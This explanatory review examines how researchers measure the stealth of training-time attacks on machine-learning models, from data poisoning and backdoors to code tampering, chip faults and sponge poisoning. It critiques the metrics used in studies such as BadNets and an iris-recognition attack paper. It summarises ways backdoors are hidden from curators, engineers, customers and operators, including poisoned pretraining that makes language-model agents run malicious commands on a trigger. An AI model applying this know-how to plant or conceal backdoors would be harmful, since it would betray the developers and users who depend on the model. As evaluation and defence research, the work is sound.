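# How the Stealth of Training-Time Attacks on Machine Learning Models Is Evaluated

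## What is a training-time attack, and from whom must it be hidden?

In a training-time attack, someone deliberately alters a machine-learning model's training data, its training code, or the training computation itself, and the finished model then does something its owner did not intend. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes these attacks from deployment-time attacks, which target a model after training, for instance by manipulating its inputs.

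A training-time attack benefits the attacker only once the model is in use, so it has to go unnoticed until then. Researchers who propose such an attack therefore commonly report on its stealth. They usually compare the corrupted model's test scores on ordinary inputs with those of a clean baseline, a model trained the same way but without the attack. Some also compare training time or response time.

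### How a classifier is trained and deployed

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labeling a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". Its weights, often millions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an answer, and training is the search for good weights. The developer starts with random weights and a dataset of correctly labeled examples, which the training program splits into batches. For each batch, the program runs the examples through the model (the forward pass) and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. It then works backwards through the model (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. Going through all the batches once is an epoch, and training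 normally runs for several. Because the starting weights are random, and usually the order of the examples is too, two honest runs produce slightly different models unless the developer fixes the seed, the number used to generate the random choices.

The developer then tests the model on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. If the score is good enough, the developer deploys the model. During deployment, the weights usually stay fixed, new inputs arrive without labels, and only the forward pass runs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through much the same process. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. In post-training, developers train them on smaller, curated datasets to follow instructions.

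### What the attacker touches

Poisoning works by altering or adding training data. In an early case that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers fed a spam filter with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate emails, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Outside the laboratory, attackers sent millions of emails in an attempt to corrupt the filter of Google's Gmail, which kept training on new messages after its release. (The NIST taxonomy also counts tampering with weights and code as poisoning. The narrower sense, data only, is the more useful one when the question is who could have noticed.)

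A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a road-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point. Gu and colleagues planted the backdoor by poisoning the data, but the term also covers backdoors planted in other ways, such as through the code.

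Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, planted backdoors by changing only the part of the training program that computes the loss. Their attacker never sees the data, the training run or the resulting model. One of their backdoors makes a model that counts the faces in a photograph covertly identify particular people instead when the trigger is present. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, point out that this kind of attack requires the least access of any they review and could affect the most victims, because so many developers build on the same public software.

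Insiders can tamper with training too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had fired an intern for interfering with the training of its models, as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The intern used malicious code, according to Yicai's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. ByteDance called rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars "seriously exaggerated". Neither account mentions a hidden behaviour in a finished model, so the case is evidence that people sabotage training runs, but not that anyone has hidden a backdoor from a large company.

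An attacker can also disturb the chip without changing the data or code. A fault is a brief disturbance, for example in the supply voltage, that makes a processor skip an instruction. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) simulated such faults in software while training a small network on handwritten digits. They forced some of the network's neurons to output zero on half the images of one chosen digit. Afterwards they could compute pictures, such as an icon under a layer of noise, that the network classified as that digit. Because they didn't disturb a real chip, their results are evidence of what the faults would do to a model, but little evidence of how hard it is to cause them on a training server.

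Sponge poisoning is meant to make the deployed model use more energy and time without losing accuracy. Some specialised chips save work by skipping multiplications by zero, and in many ordinary networks a large share of the neurons output zero for any given input. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, trained networks so that more neurons give non-zero outputs and the chip can skip less. One of their examples is a wearable health monitor, whose battery would run down sooner. Despite the name, their attacker tampers with some of the weight updates during training and need not alter the data. The attack removes this saving only on chips that skip zeros.

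### The scores

Researchers use scores to judge both whether an attack works and whether it is noticeable. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and clean accuracy is that share on ordinary inputs without a trigger. For a given class, precision is the share of inputs assigned to the class that belong there, and recall is the share of inputs belonging to the class that the model assigns to it. The F-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and the macro F-score is the unweighted average of the F-scores of all classes.

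Suppose a test set holds 90 speed-limit signs and 10 stop signs, and a model classifies 88 of the speed-limit signs and 6 of the stop signs correctly. Its accuracy is 94%. It labels 8 images as stop signs, 6 of them correctly, so for stop signs its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F-score is 0.67. For speed-limit signs the F-score is 0.97. The macro F-score, the mean of the two, is 0.82. It is lower than the accuracy because it gives the 10 stop signs as much weight as the 90 speed-limit signs. An attack that reduced performance only on a rare class could therefore lower the macro F-score while barely changing accuracy.

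Most classifiers also attach a confidence to each answer. The last step of the network, the softmax function, turns the raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to one. For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The class with the largest number is the answer, and that number is the softmax confidence. It can be high even when the answer is wrong. In one example from Breier and colleagues, their corrupted network classified a picture made by altering a handwritten 4 as a 7, with more than 90% confidence.

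The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the corrupted model does what the attacker wants. If the model reads 45 of 50 stop signs with the sticker as speed limits, the rate is 90%. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt, which varies. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 32 tries at each test prompt and counted a success if at least one try produced the malicious command. If every try had an independent 8% chance of success, that rule would turn 8% into about 93%. The rule is reasonable, because a deployed system meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, but the resulting rate is not comparable with a rate per single try.

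### Effective is not the same as unnoticed

An attack is effective if it does what the attacker intended, and stealthy if nobody notices it. Many attacks are effective but not stealthy. In 2016, for example, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft updated from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Poisoning that severely degrades a model's general performance usually shows up in accuracy, precision, recall and F-scores, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because the drop is large.

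An experiment by Hu and colleagues separates the two properties more cleanly. They mixed poisoned documents into a pretraining corpus, at 0.1% of the text, and then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Under the 32-try rule, the attack's success rate on the largest model (4 billion parameters) was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, but only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. On ordinary benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% across both triggers, and a clean model scored 58.3%. The clean figure comes from a single training run, so the 0.2-point difference means little, but a tester who had only those benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect either backdoor.

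The two goals sometimes conflict. Breier and colleagues could make their attack easier by disturbing training on more images of the chosen digit, but a network that never trains properly on a digit will fail to recognise it, and someone will notice that in the scores for that digit. So they required the attacked network's accuracy to be close to the clean network's, both overall and for each class. They also wanted the doctored images to be too varied to block easily with a list. They call both requirements stealth, but the first concerns someone who tests the model and the second someone who filters its inputs.

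Stealth is always relative to an observer and to what that observer measures. An attack can be hidden from someone who only queries a model but detectable by someone who inspects its weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this by calling a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the corrupted model from an honestly trained one. In the weaker version of the definition, the procedure can only send inputs and read the answers. In the stronger version, it also gets the full description of the model, including the weights. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the paper shows how to achieve the weaker kind for any classifier, but the stronger kind only for a few simple training methods.

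### Five observers

Five people may stand between the attacker and success. In a firm that does everything itself, one team may hold several of these positions. Outsourcing splits them up, and each person then sees less. A typical division looks like this:

| Observer | Training data | Loss curve | Training time | Test score | Weights | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data curator | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
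| Training engineer | Samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In trials |
| Customer who receives the model | If they supplied it | Rarely | Delivery date at most | Yes, on their own data | Usually | In trials |
| Operator who hosts it | No | No | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, for all requests |
| User | No | No | No | No | No | For their own requests |

Only the dataset's curator is well placed to spot poisoned data, but it can be hard to find in a large dataset. Hu and colleagues used a corpus of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which one in a thousand was poisoned. Some of their poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts, which a curator could filter out by format. Others stated the same rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix, and these worked better in most configurations. The curator can't help against tampering with code or chips. For example,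 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code attack generates poisoned inputs inside the running program, so the dataset on disk stays clean.

An engineer who watches training can check the loss curve, the logs, the running time and the code. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack code adds another forward and backward pass for each extra objective. The attacker can reduce this extra computation, but an engineer could in principle notice the time it takes. The automated tests were weak in the three popular code libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined. These tests checked that the loss array had the right dimensions but did not check its value. Randomness in the hardware makes a stricter test awkward to write.

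In most of this literature, the attack must be hidden from the customer. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a dataset and a model design to an outside trainer, gets weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on private held-out data reaches a target. The attacker cannot see the held-out data but does not need to, because a backdoor does not change the model's answers on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy, but random checks will almost never hit the rare inputs on which the seller has changed the answer. Cinà and colleagues consider a customer who also caps energy use, and show that the attacker can tune a sponge attack to stay under the cap.

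Operators can measure the model's response times and power consumption under real load, which nobody upstream can do. These are the measurements that matter for detecting sponge poisoning. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) tested models that process sensor data and found that energy use and response time both rose with the share of sponge samples in training. But an operator who has only hosted the corrupted version may assume its speed is normal.

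Users see the answers they receive and how long they wait for them. In Hu and colleagues' scenario, the user unknowingly supplies the trigger by asking for help with files whose path contains the company's name. To notice anything wrong, the user would have to read the commands that the agent runs. Not all users are on the owner's side. In the bank example, the dishonest seller later offers loan applicants a paid service, telling them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan. Those applicants know about the backdoor and have good reason to keep it secret.

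## What does a stealth evaluation measure in practice?

In the short conference paper *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training*, Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues (2023) discuss all three of the usual comparisons: test scores, training time and response time. They attacked classifiers that identify people from photographs of their irises. They defined each of their four measures with a formula, so readers can check their conclusions against the numbers. They concluded that the attack was both effective and stealthy, but the numbers only partly support this.

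### The experiment

A training program holds the training images in memory and reuses them in every epoch. The attack alters some of these images between epochs without changing their labels. One version pastes part of another eye picture over a random area of each selected image. The other replaces the selected images with a randomly chosen image from the training set. The attacker needs access to the memory but not knowledge of the network's design, and the original files do not change. According to Al-qudah and colleagues, developers check their data before training and rarely look at what the memory holds afterwards. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it on any developers.

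The attack is meant to make training unstable, so that the finished network gives unreliable probabilities. It is untargeted, meaning it isn't aimed at getting any particular person misidentified.

The dataset contained 37,912 images of the left and right eyes of 48 people, some of them with glasses or half-closed eyes. Al-qudah and colleagues set aside 100 images per person for testing, 4,800 in all. They trained three standard image-recognition networks (DenseNet, VGG and Xception) for ten epochs each on rented cloud graphics processors (Google Colab Pro). In each round of the attack, they altered 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training images. They ran a round either after every epoch or only once, after the first. The four percentages, two schedules and two versions of the attack gave sixteen attack settings per network, plus a clean baseline.

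They stopped at 20% because, they write, this is typically the highest poisoning rate in the literature. But a poisoning rate usually means the share of the whole training set that the attacker corrupts. Here each round alters a fresh random sample and the altered images accumulate, so an attacker who strikes after every epoch corrupts much more of the training set than the stated rate. There are nine rounds between the first epoch and the tenth. At 20% per round, the chance that an image is never altered is 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, so by the tenth epoch the attack has altered about 87% of the training images at least once. At 5% per round, it has altered about 37%.

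### Three conditions for stealth

Al-qudah and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the evaluation metrics of the corrupted classifier are close to those of the clean baseline. They also require that the attack add no observable time to training. Their remaining condition is that the attack leave packet delay unchanged when the classifier runs in the cloud, which is roughly a condition on how long users wait for an answer. They did not measure this delay. They inferred that it would not change, because the attack acts only during training and the deployed network runs in the usual way. (Sponge poisoning also acts only during training, and it does change response time, so the inference does not hold in general.)

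The condition on metrics comes from the chip-fault study by Breier and colleagues, who wrote that the corrupted network's accuracy, both overall and for each class, "should be close to the benign accuracy", meaning the clean network's. Neither that study nor the paper that adopted its condition specifies in advance how close the two accuracies must be.

Breier and colleagues' results suggest what they would accept. They trained 100 corrupted versions of a simple network, which scored between 96.9% and 98% on ordinary test images, compared with about 97.3% for the clean one. They also trained five corrupted versions of a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. These scored between 95% and 97%, compared with 97% for the clean one. They described both groups as indistinguishable from clean networks. That seems fair for the first group, since the clean score lies inside its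 range. But a network with 95% accuracy makes five mistakes per hundred images, while the clean convolutional network makes three. The attack failed on the 95% network because the attacker could not compute any picture that exploited the backdoor. The two convolutional networks on which the attack worked both scored 97%.

Al-qudah and colleagues adopted the definition with two changes. They replaced accuracy with the macro F-score, and they dropped the requirement that each class stay close to its clean score, even though a small drop in the average over 48 people can hide a large drop for a few of them. More importantly, they applied the definition to a different type of attack.

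### The four measures

Two of the measures are meant to show stealth. The Performance Degradation Measure (PDM) compares test scores, and the Training Time Difference (TTD) compares running times:

PDM = macro F-score of the clean baseline − macro F-score of the corrupted model

TTD = training time under attack − training time of the clean baseline

The other two are meant to show effectiveness. The Average of Loss Change (ALC) describes how the loss moved during training. If ℓᵢ is the loss at epoch i and E is the number of epochs, then

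ALC = [(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀) + (ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + … + (ℓ_E − ℓ_E₋₁)] ÷ (E − 1)

In normal training the loss falls, so the ALC is negative. Al-qudah and colleagues interpret a positive value as a sign of poor training, and therefore of a successful attack.

The Average Inference Probability (AIP) is the network's average confidence on the test images:

AIP = average over all test images of the highest probability that the network gives to any class

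(The printed formula has "argmax", which would return the class, but the surrounding text makes clear that the class's probability is meant.) An AIP lower than the clean baseline's counts as a success for the attacker.

| Measure | Offered as evidence of | DenseNet | VGG | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM, average | Stealth | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| TTD, largest | Stealth | 63 seconds or less | 63 seconds or less | 63 seconds or less |
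| AIP, largest drop | Effectiveness | 15.37% | 14.68% | 24.88% |
| ALC, at least 10% of images altered after every epoch | Effectiveness | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The abstract presents the largest drops in confidence (AIP), up to a quarter, alongside average drops in F-score (PDM) of only one or two points. Xception's 24.88% drop in confidence came from the strongest attack, which replaced 20% of the images after every epoch. When Al-qudah and colleagues ran the same attack only once, Xception's confidence fell by 5%. Its average PDM of 1.5% presumably covers both mild settings like that one and severe ones. The text does not give the F-score drop at the setting that produced the 24.88%, which a reader would need for a like-for-like comparison.

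The largest PDM of all occurred on VGG, again with 20% of the images replaced after every epoch, but its size appears only as a point on a chart. It could be well above the average of 1.9 points. If that average covers all sixteen settings and the eight one-off attacks had a PDM of zero on VGG, the eight repeated attacks would have to average 3.8 points, and the largest would be higher still.

Al-qudah and colleagues also do not give the clean training time, so readers cannot tell what share of a run the 63 seconds represent. They mention cross-validation, which normally involves training several models on different splits of the data, but do not report how much the results varied between runs. With 4,800 test images and no repeats, it is hard to tell how much of a one-point gap is due to the attack rather than chance.

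### What the engineer would see

The ALC is an odd measure of instability, because almost everything in the sum cancels. Each epoch's loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and last values:

ALC = (ℓ_E − ℓ₀) ÷ (E − 1)

Suppose the loss runs 2.0, 1.4, 1.5, 2.3. The changes are −0.6, +0.1 and +0.8, which add up to +0.3, the last loss minus the first (2.3 − 2.0). A run of 2.0, 0.4, 3.0, 2.3 is far more erratic but gives the same result. A positive ALC therefore means only that the loss ended higher than it began, and a loss that swung wildly but ended low would count as stable.

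That happened in every experiment in which the attack altered at least 10% of the images after every epoch. This is hard to reconcile with stealth, because the loss curve is one of the first things an engineer looks at. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* explains that an upward slope implies the model is getting worse. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, covers the same subject in a lesson in its course *Understanding Learning Curves*. The lesson shows developers how to send the loss to an online dashboard during training and mentions that they can set alerts for anomalous behaviour.

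An engineer also does not need a clean baseline to find a rising loss suspicious. If the loss is higher after ten epochs than at the start, the engineer knows that something went wrong. Noticing a lower F-score does require a baseline, because the engineer cannot tell from a macro F-score of, say, 94% that a clean run would have given 96%.

That engineer might still not suspect an attack. A rising or erratic loss can have innocent causes, such as a learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) that is too high, but bad data is also among the standard explanations. *Overfitting*, a lesson in Google's machine-learning course, names a burst of outliers in the data as a possible cause of a sharp jump in the loss. For a loss that oscillates, it advises developers to look for bad examples and remove them. An engineer who followed that advice would inspect the data, but one who checked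 only the files on disk would find nothing wrong, because the attack alters the copy in memory.

Al-qudah and colleagues don't say which loss they recorded, and this affects how alarming the curve would look. The training loss is computed on the images the network is learning from, and the validation or test loss on images held back. If they recorded the training loss, the increase may come largely from altered images that no longer fit their labels, and the network might still do well on clean photographs. An increase in the loss on clean held-out images would mean that the finished network itself had become worse. The engineer would normally see both curves. It is also unclear whether ℓ₀ is the loss before any training or the loss after the first epoch, which always used unaltered images.

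In the one-off attacks, by contrast, the ALC stayed negative in every experiment, so the loss still fell, only more slowly than in the clean run. But confidence also fell only slightly in these experiments, so the attack was easiest to hide when it had the least effect.

### Effective means different

The confidence measure raises a similar difficulty, because a classifier's confidence can fall a long way before any answer changes. If a network gives the right person a probability of 0.95 before the attack and 0.70 after it, the answer, accuracy and F-score all stay the same. The cross-entropy loss, which Al-qudah and colleagues used in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For this image it rises about sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.36. Hugging Face makes the same point to explain why accuracy curves move in steps while loss curves are smooth.

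This is how confidence could fall by up to a quarter while the F-score fell much less on average. Anyone who compared average confidence with the clean baseline would still see the drop immediately, and average confidence is easy to compute from the same test run that gives the F-score. Confidence and loss are both evaluation metrics of the corrupted classifier. Al-qudah and colleagues adopted a definition in which a stealthy attack keeps the evaluation metrics close to the baseline's, yet they demonstrate effectiveness by showing that these two metrics moved far from it. The attack therefore meets their definition of stealth only if the definition excludes confidence and loss.

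They conclude that effectiveness and stealth both increase as the attacker alters more images, alters more of each image and strikes more often. Their results support this for effectiveness but suggest the opposite for stealth, because the largest F-score drop came when all three factors were at their strongest settings.

The attack might still go undetected by a customer who receives the finished network and checks only its macro F-score against a target, since this customer never sees the loss curve and may never look at the probabilities. But if the network meets the target, it is unclear what the attacker has gained. Lower confidence would do damage if, for instance, a door opened only for matches above a set probability, because the system would then turn away people who are entitled to enter. Al-qudah and colleagues mention the rejection of authorised people as a general risk to biometric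 systems, but they did not test such a threshold. And if the attack did cause many rejections, the people refused entry would notice.

### Why the definition suits backdoors

Breier and colleagues' definition works for their own attack because a backdoor's effect and its side effects appear on different inputs. They measured effectiveness on specially made pictures and stealth on ordinary handwritten digits, so the first score could be high while the second stayed unchanged. An untargeted attack has no special inputs, so any effect it has appears on the ordinary inputs that the tester also uses.

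Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared untargeted and backdoor attacks under the same conditions. They trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing, and tested each on 2,000 clean images. For the untargeted attack, they used label flipping, giving 5, 10 or 20% of the training images a random wrong label. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on the same percentages of training images and relabelled them all as one fixed class.

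With 20% of the labels wrong, the macro F-score of a logistic regression fell by 7.2 points on the digits. The backdoor at the same rate lowered the model's accuracy by 0.25 points, and the model assigned 98.8% of the images with the white square to the attacker's class. Across all the backdoor experiments, the attack success rate was at least 96.7%. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points on the digits and fell by up to 3.3 points on the clothing images.

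Label flipping hardly affected the third classifier, a random forest in which 100 decision trees vote. Even with 20% of the labels wrong, it lost only 0.75 points of accuracy on the digits. The attack was very stealthy by the usual test, which compares accuracy with the clean baseline, but an attack meant to lower accuracy has failed if accuracy stays near that baseline.

The iris attack falls between the two types. When it replaces a whole image but keeps the label, the new image usually shows someone other than the person named, so the result resembles label flipping. However, its stated aim is to distort the probabilities, so it could do some damage that the F-score does not measure. That damage would stay hidden only as long as nobody looked at the probabilities.

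*Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) describes this tension in poisoning. It points out that an attacker who aims only for maximum damage may produce outliers in the training data that even a simple filter would remove. The NIST taxonomy uses the term "availability attacks" for attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, because they are meant to make the model unusable. If such an attack succeeds, the model cannot score normally on a good test.

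### Which measurements count as stealth?

Researchers disagree about which measurements show stealth and which show effectiveness. The clearest example is the loss curve, which the iris study uses as evidence that the attack works if the curve is disturbed. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies malicious code in the software that developers use to adapt a language model, and it treats an undisturbed loss curve as evidence that the victim will not notice the attack. The second usage is closer to the ordinary meaning of stealth because it is based on what the victim can see.

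The word "stealth" also covers largely unrelated properties. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that some authors use it to mean that the model performs normally on clean data, others that the attack is efficient, and others that the poisoned examples carry correct labels. The review uses the term only for whether an attack escapes an automatic detector or a human reviewer, and it separates the stealth of the poisoned data from the stealth of the finished model. By that definition, the iris study did not test stealth, because it used neither a detector nor a human reviewer.

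Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer*, published in 2026 by INSS, an Israeli security research institute, describes effectiveness and stealth as "often competing" dimensions. It also gives a rule of thumb, absent from the two earlier papers, that effective attacks keep the model within about 1% of its original performance on clean data. All three of the average F-score drops that Al-qudah and colleagues report are slightly larger than that. The primer measures the success of untargeted attacks by how much they degrade the model overall, so a successful one would break the 1% rule almost by definition.

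Recent work still compares the attacked model's scores and speed with those of a clean model. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) attacks multi-exit networks, which save time by letting easy inputs leave after a few layers. The attack makes the point at which an input leaves reveal something private about that input. As evidence of stealth, the paper reports that accuracy fell by at most 1.3% relative to clean models and that the speedup from early exits fell by less than 0.1 in most settings. It reports exceptions on BreakHis, a medical image dataset, where the speedup fell by 0.55 and 0.71. Because the paper gives the worst cases as well as the typical ones, readers can judge whether an operator would notice the attack, which they can't do from the averages in the iris study.

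## How is a corrupted model's performance compared with a clean model's?

To judge whether a model's test score is suspicious, some testers compare it with a fixed target, and others compare it with a clean model's score. An attack can pass one comparison and fail the other.

### A target or a twin

The fixed target is the acceptance test in *BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues write as

A(F, D) ≥ a*

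where F is the delivered model, D is the customer's held-out data, A is the model's accuracy on that data and a* is the lowest accuracy the customer will accept. The customer might set a* from experience with the task, from a service agreement with the trainer, or from the accuracy of a simpler in-house model. None of these requires a clean model of the same design, which the customer usually lacks.

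Gu and colleagues say that the attacker must not reduce accuracy on the held-out data, and they restate this as the inequality above, but the two conditions are different. Their clean road-sign classifier scored 90.0%, and a corrupted one, whose trigger was a sticker of a bomb, scored 87.1%. A customer with a target of 85% would accept the corrupted model, but a customer who had also trained a clean twin would see that it was 2.9 points less accurate than the twin. Another corrupted model, whose trigger was a flower, scored 90.2%, which is no worse than the clean model, but it would fail a target of 92%. The clean model would fail that target too, so the failure would not be evidence of an attack.

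A low target also lets the attacker do more damage. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US road-sign classifier on Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it might do. The resulting model scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. They then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger. With a multiplier of 20, the scores were 68.3% and 45.1%, and with a multiplier of 70 they were 60.8% and 32.8%. The clean twin scored 72.7% on ordinary signs. An attacker who had to match the twin could hardly use the multiplier, since even a value of 10 lowered the score to 71.3%, whereas one who knew that the customer's target was 60% could go up to 70. Targets based on a simpler in-house model are especially prone to this problem, because customers usually outsource training to get a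 better model than they can build themselves.

### Before and after the attack

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared each corrupted model with a model that had not been attacked. They trained some of their models from scratch and fine-tuned others, which means they took an existing model and continued training it on new data or for a new task.

| Task | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with the attack | Accuracy on the backdoor task |
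|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs, from scratch | 65.3% | 65.3% | 99% |
| Objects, fine-tuned, nine-pixel trigger | 69.1% | 69.1% | 99% |
| Objects, fine-tuned, one-pixel trigger | 69.1% | 68.9% | 99% |
| Objects, fine-tuned, toy in the scene as trigger | 69.1% | 68.7% | 99% |
| Two-digit handwritten numbers, from scratch | 95.8% | 96.0% | 95% |
| Number of faces in a photograph, fine-tuned | 87.3% | 86.9% | 62% |
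| Positive or negative film reviews, fine-tuned | 91.4% | 91.3% | 98% |

The largest loss is 0.4 points. The differences amount to only a few test examples, since 0.1 points is five of 5,000 test reviews and 0.4 points is about ten of 2,444 test photographs of faces.

The rows do not all use the same kind of baseline. The 69.1% for fine-tuned object recognition is the existing model's score before the attack, and the corrupted models were then trained for five more epochs. A clean model trained for the same five extra epochs without the attack might have scored higher or lower than 69.1%. The difference in those rows therefore combines the effect of the attack with the effect of extra training.

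A clean model's score also depends on its training settings. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured the time and memory that a lighter version of the film-review attack used, accuracy ranged from 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack and from 90.4% to 91.2% with it. The clean models' scores varied by 0.7 points, while the two ranges differ by only 0.3 points at the low end and 0.2 at the high end. A tester whose baseline was trained with different settings from the suspect model could easily mistake the effect of those settings for an attack, or miss an attack because the two effects cancelled out.

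### When the corrupted model scores higher

The model for two-digit numbers was slightly more accurate with its backdoors (96.04%) than without them (95.76%). This gain depended on how the attack code combined the ordinary task with the backdoor tasks. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave each task a fixed weight of one third, accuracy fell to 94.48%. Gu and colleagues also reported gains for the flower model and for their Swedish classifier, which scored 2.2 points higher than its clean counterpart when the backdoor was at its original strength.

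Whether such a gain counts as stealthy depends on what the tester wants to know. On PDM, the signed difference from the iris study, a gain of 2.2 points counts as −2.2. If a lower PDM means a stealthier attack, a model that beats the baseline is stealthier than one that matches it exactly. That is reasonable if the only risk to the attacker is that the customer rejects the model, since customers don't reject classifiers for being too accurate. The absolute difference, which ignores the sign, is the better measure for someone checking whether the training went as it should, because an unexplained gain of 2.2 points is as informative as a loss of the same size.

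The choice between signed and absolute differences matters even more when researchers average over many models, because gains and losses cancel in a signed average. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10 poisoned ones, which taught the models to include a chosen word, such as a particular year, in the poems they wrote. They then compared each poisoned model with the original on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. The absolute difference averaged 1.0 point over the 36 comparisons, while the signed average was a gain of 0.1 points, because 17 of the changes were gains. The researchers reported the absolute average, which is the stricter choice. Reporting the signed average would have made the scores look almost unchanged, although the largest single change was 3.4 points.

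### Classes that fall while the average holds

Averages over classes raise a similar problem. These are the scores of the road-sign classifiers on ordinary images, with a plain mean of the three classes added in the last row:

| | Clean | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Speed-limit signs | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Warning signs | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
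| Average reported by Gu and colleagues | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Plain mean of the classes | 89.7% | 88.0% | 85.4% | 89.2% |

The bomb-trigger model's accuracy on speed-limit signs was 12 points below the clean model's, while its reported average was 2.9 points below. Gu and colleagues call the averages comparable and do not discuss the speed-limit signs. The reported averages fit weights of about 30% for stop signs, 23% for speed-limit signs and 47% for warning signs, which presumably reflect the number of test images in each class. The class with the largest drop therefore had the smallest weight. The weighting also turns a loss into a gain for the flower-trigger model, whose reported average is 0.2 points above the clean model's but whose unweighted mean is 0.4 points below.

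The Swedish classifier's gain of 2.2 points is just as uneven. Accuracy on mandatory signs rose from 55.3% to 69.0%, but it fell by 4.6 points on warning signs and by 3.9 on prohibitory signs, losses that would matter to a driver despite the higher average.

The more classes there are, the less each one affects the average. The iris data of Al-qudah and colleagues covers 48 people, with 100 test images each. Suppose that a network recognises everyone perfectly until an attack makes it fail on every image of one person. Accuracy falls by 100 images in 4,800, or 2.1 points. The macro F-score also loses 2.1 points because one of its 48 terms drops to zero, and it loses about one more point if the network spreads the 100 images evenly over the other people, which lowers their precision. If the network still recognises the person half the time, the macro F-score falls by only 1.2 points, which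 equals the average drop that Al-qudah and colleagues reported for DenseNet. Their figures don't show whether the attack caused one person to be misidentified half the time or made recognition slightly worse for everyone.

The face-counting model may have a similar problem. About 63% of its training photographs show one tagged person, and fewer than 4% show four. If the test photographs have the same mix, about 88 of them show four people. The 0.4-point drop in accuracy amounts to about ten additional mistakes. If those mistakes all fell on the photographs of four people, instead of being spread over the whole test set, accuracy on those photographs would drop by about 11 points.

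Scoring each class separately solves much of this problem, and a customer can do it without a clean model for comparison. The bomb model meets an overall target of 85% but would have failed a requirement of at least 80% on every type of road sign. Scores for individual classes are less precise, because each class has fewer test images than the whole set. With 100 images per person, a single image changes that person's recall by one percentage point.

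### Equal scores, different answers

Two models can have the same accuracy, even in every class, and still give different answers to many inputs. Take two models that each classify 950 of 1,000 images correctly. If they make the same 50 mistakes and give the same wrong answers, they never disagree. If their mistakes fall on different images, they disagree on 100 images, or 10%. In general, two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so

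|p − q| ≤ disagreement ≤ (1 − p) + (1 − q)

where p and q are the two accuracies. (The upper limit can't exceed 100%, of course.) The less accurate the models are, the less their scores reveal about whether they behave alike. The two object-recognition models that both scored 65.3% could in principle disagree on as many as 69.4% of the photographs.

The accuracy gap measures how many more mistakes one model makes than the other, but not whether they make the same mistakes. If only the clean model is right on 30 of 1,000 images and only the corrupted model is right on another 28, the gap is 0.2 percentage points, but the models disagree on at least 58 images. Prediction disagreement counts every image on which their answers differ. Because comparing the answers requires no labels, disagreement can be measured on far more data than accuracy.

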